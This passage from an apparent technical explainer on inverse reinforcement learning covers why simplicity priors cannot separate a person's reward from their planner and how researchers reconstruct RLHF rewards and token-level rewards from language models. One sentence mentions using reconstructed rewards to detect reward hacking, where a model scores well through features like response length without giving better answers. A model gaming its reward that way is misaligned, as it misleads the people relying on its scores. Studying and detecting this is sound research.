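| Follows the observed policy whatever the cost | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 |

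Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest pair of planner and reward would probably favour degenerate pairs over a realistic account of a person. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Any pair that explains the behaviour can be used to generate it, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Some degenerate pairs are almost that simple, because a few fixed lines of code can turn a program for the behaviour into a planner that ignores its reward, or into a reward for doing exactly what the agent does. A realistic account has to describe both preferences and biases, so they expect it to be more complex.

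The theorem holds only up to a constant that depends on the programming language, so it does not settle every close comparison. But it does show that simplicity gives no general reason to prefer the realistic account. Reversing both the reward and the planner's aim also adds only a few lines of code, so an observer who relies on simplicity alone could conclude that a person wants the opposite of what they actually want.

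Strongly convex penalties have the same limitation when used to measure simplicity. A squared penalty centred at zero is the same for c and −c, and it is zero for the zero cost. The method rejects the maximising planner only because the gap G(c) is defined on the assumption that the expert is trying to minimise its cost. New environments cannot test this part of the assumption, since a minimiser of c and a maximiser of −c behave identically in every environment. Such environments can rule out the charge for avoided actions in the third row, provided the same cost has to apply in each one.

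A prior centred away from zero does distinguish c from −c, because it includes a belief about what the expert wants. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an assumption of this kind, which observation cannot supply, is always necessary. The penalty weight then also reflects a judgement about the expert's competence, as in the earlier 70–30 example. An analyst with independent evidence of the expert's mistakes can use it to choose α.

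### Rewards recovered from language models

Language models offer an unusual opportunity to check recovered rewards. Developers often train them with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model scores the responses. Researchers who run this training themselves know the reward that produced the behaviour.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, reconstruct the reward by comparing a model's responses before and after this training. Training usually includes a penalty with weight β for moving away from the original model. If training reaches the optimum, the reward of response y to prompt x is

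R(x,y) = β log[π_after(y|x)/π_before(y|x)] + b(x),

where b(x) can be any function of the prompt. To estimate it, they give a network one response from the trained model and several from the original, and teach it to pick out the first. They report a correlation of at least 0.89 with the true reward in every configuration. New models trained on the reconstructed reward won between 48% and 52% of comparisons with the models they were meant to reproduce.

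The behaviour determines the scale of the reward in this formula only if the analyst knows β, as with τ in the entropy model. It doesn't determine the offset b(x), so the reconstructed reward can rank two responses to the same prompt but can't show whether a response to one prompt has a higher reward than a response to another. The behaviour also gives no evidence about the reward of responses that neither model produces.

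A close fit to the two models is also weak evidence for the explanation. For any two models that can produce the same responses, the formula defines a reward that accounts for their difference exactly, even if training stopped early or the change had another cause. Comparing the reconstructed reward with the known one is a stronger test. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that several rewards can lead to the same model, but say they need only one that explains the change in behaviour. They use the reconstruction to find signs of reward hacking, where a model scores highly through features such as length without giving better answers.

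Li and colleagues took models trained only on demonstrations and recovered a reward for each token, the short piece of text a model produces at each step. In one example, they changed a correct solution to an arithmetic problem so that it multiplied by 2.2 instead of 1.2, and the wrong digit received a low reward. They applied the method to four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using 100,000 demonstrations.

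The token rewards are determined only up to shaping terms, as in any single environment. If v is zero at the end of a response, shaping moves credit between tokens without changing which responses are best. Adding a token to a text always has the same effect, so this part of the ambiguity is harmless for writing new responses. If the model also uses software tools whose results can change, its transitions can change too, and different choices of v can lead to different behaviour.
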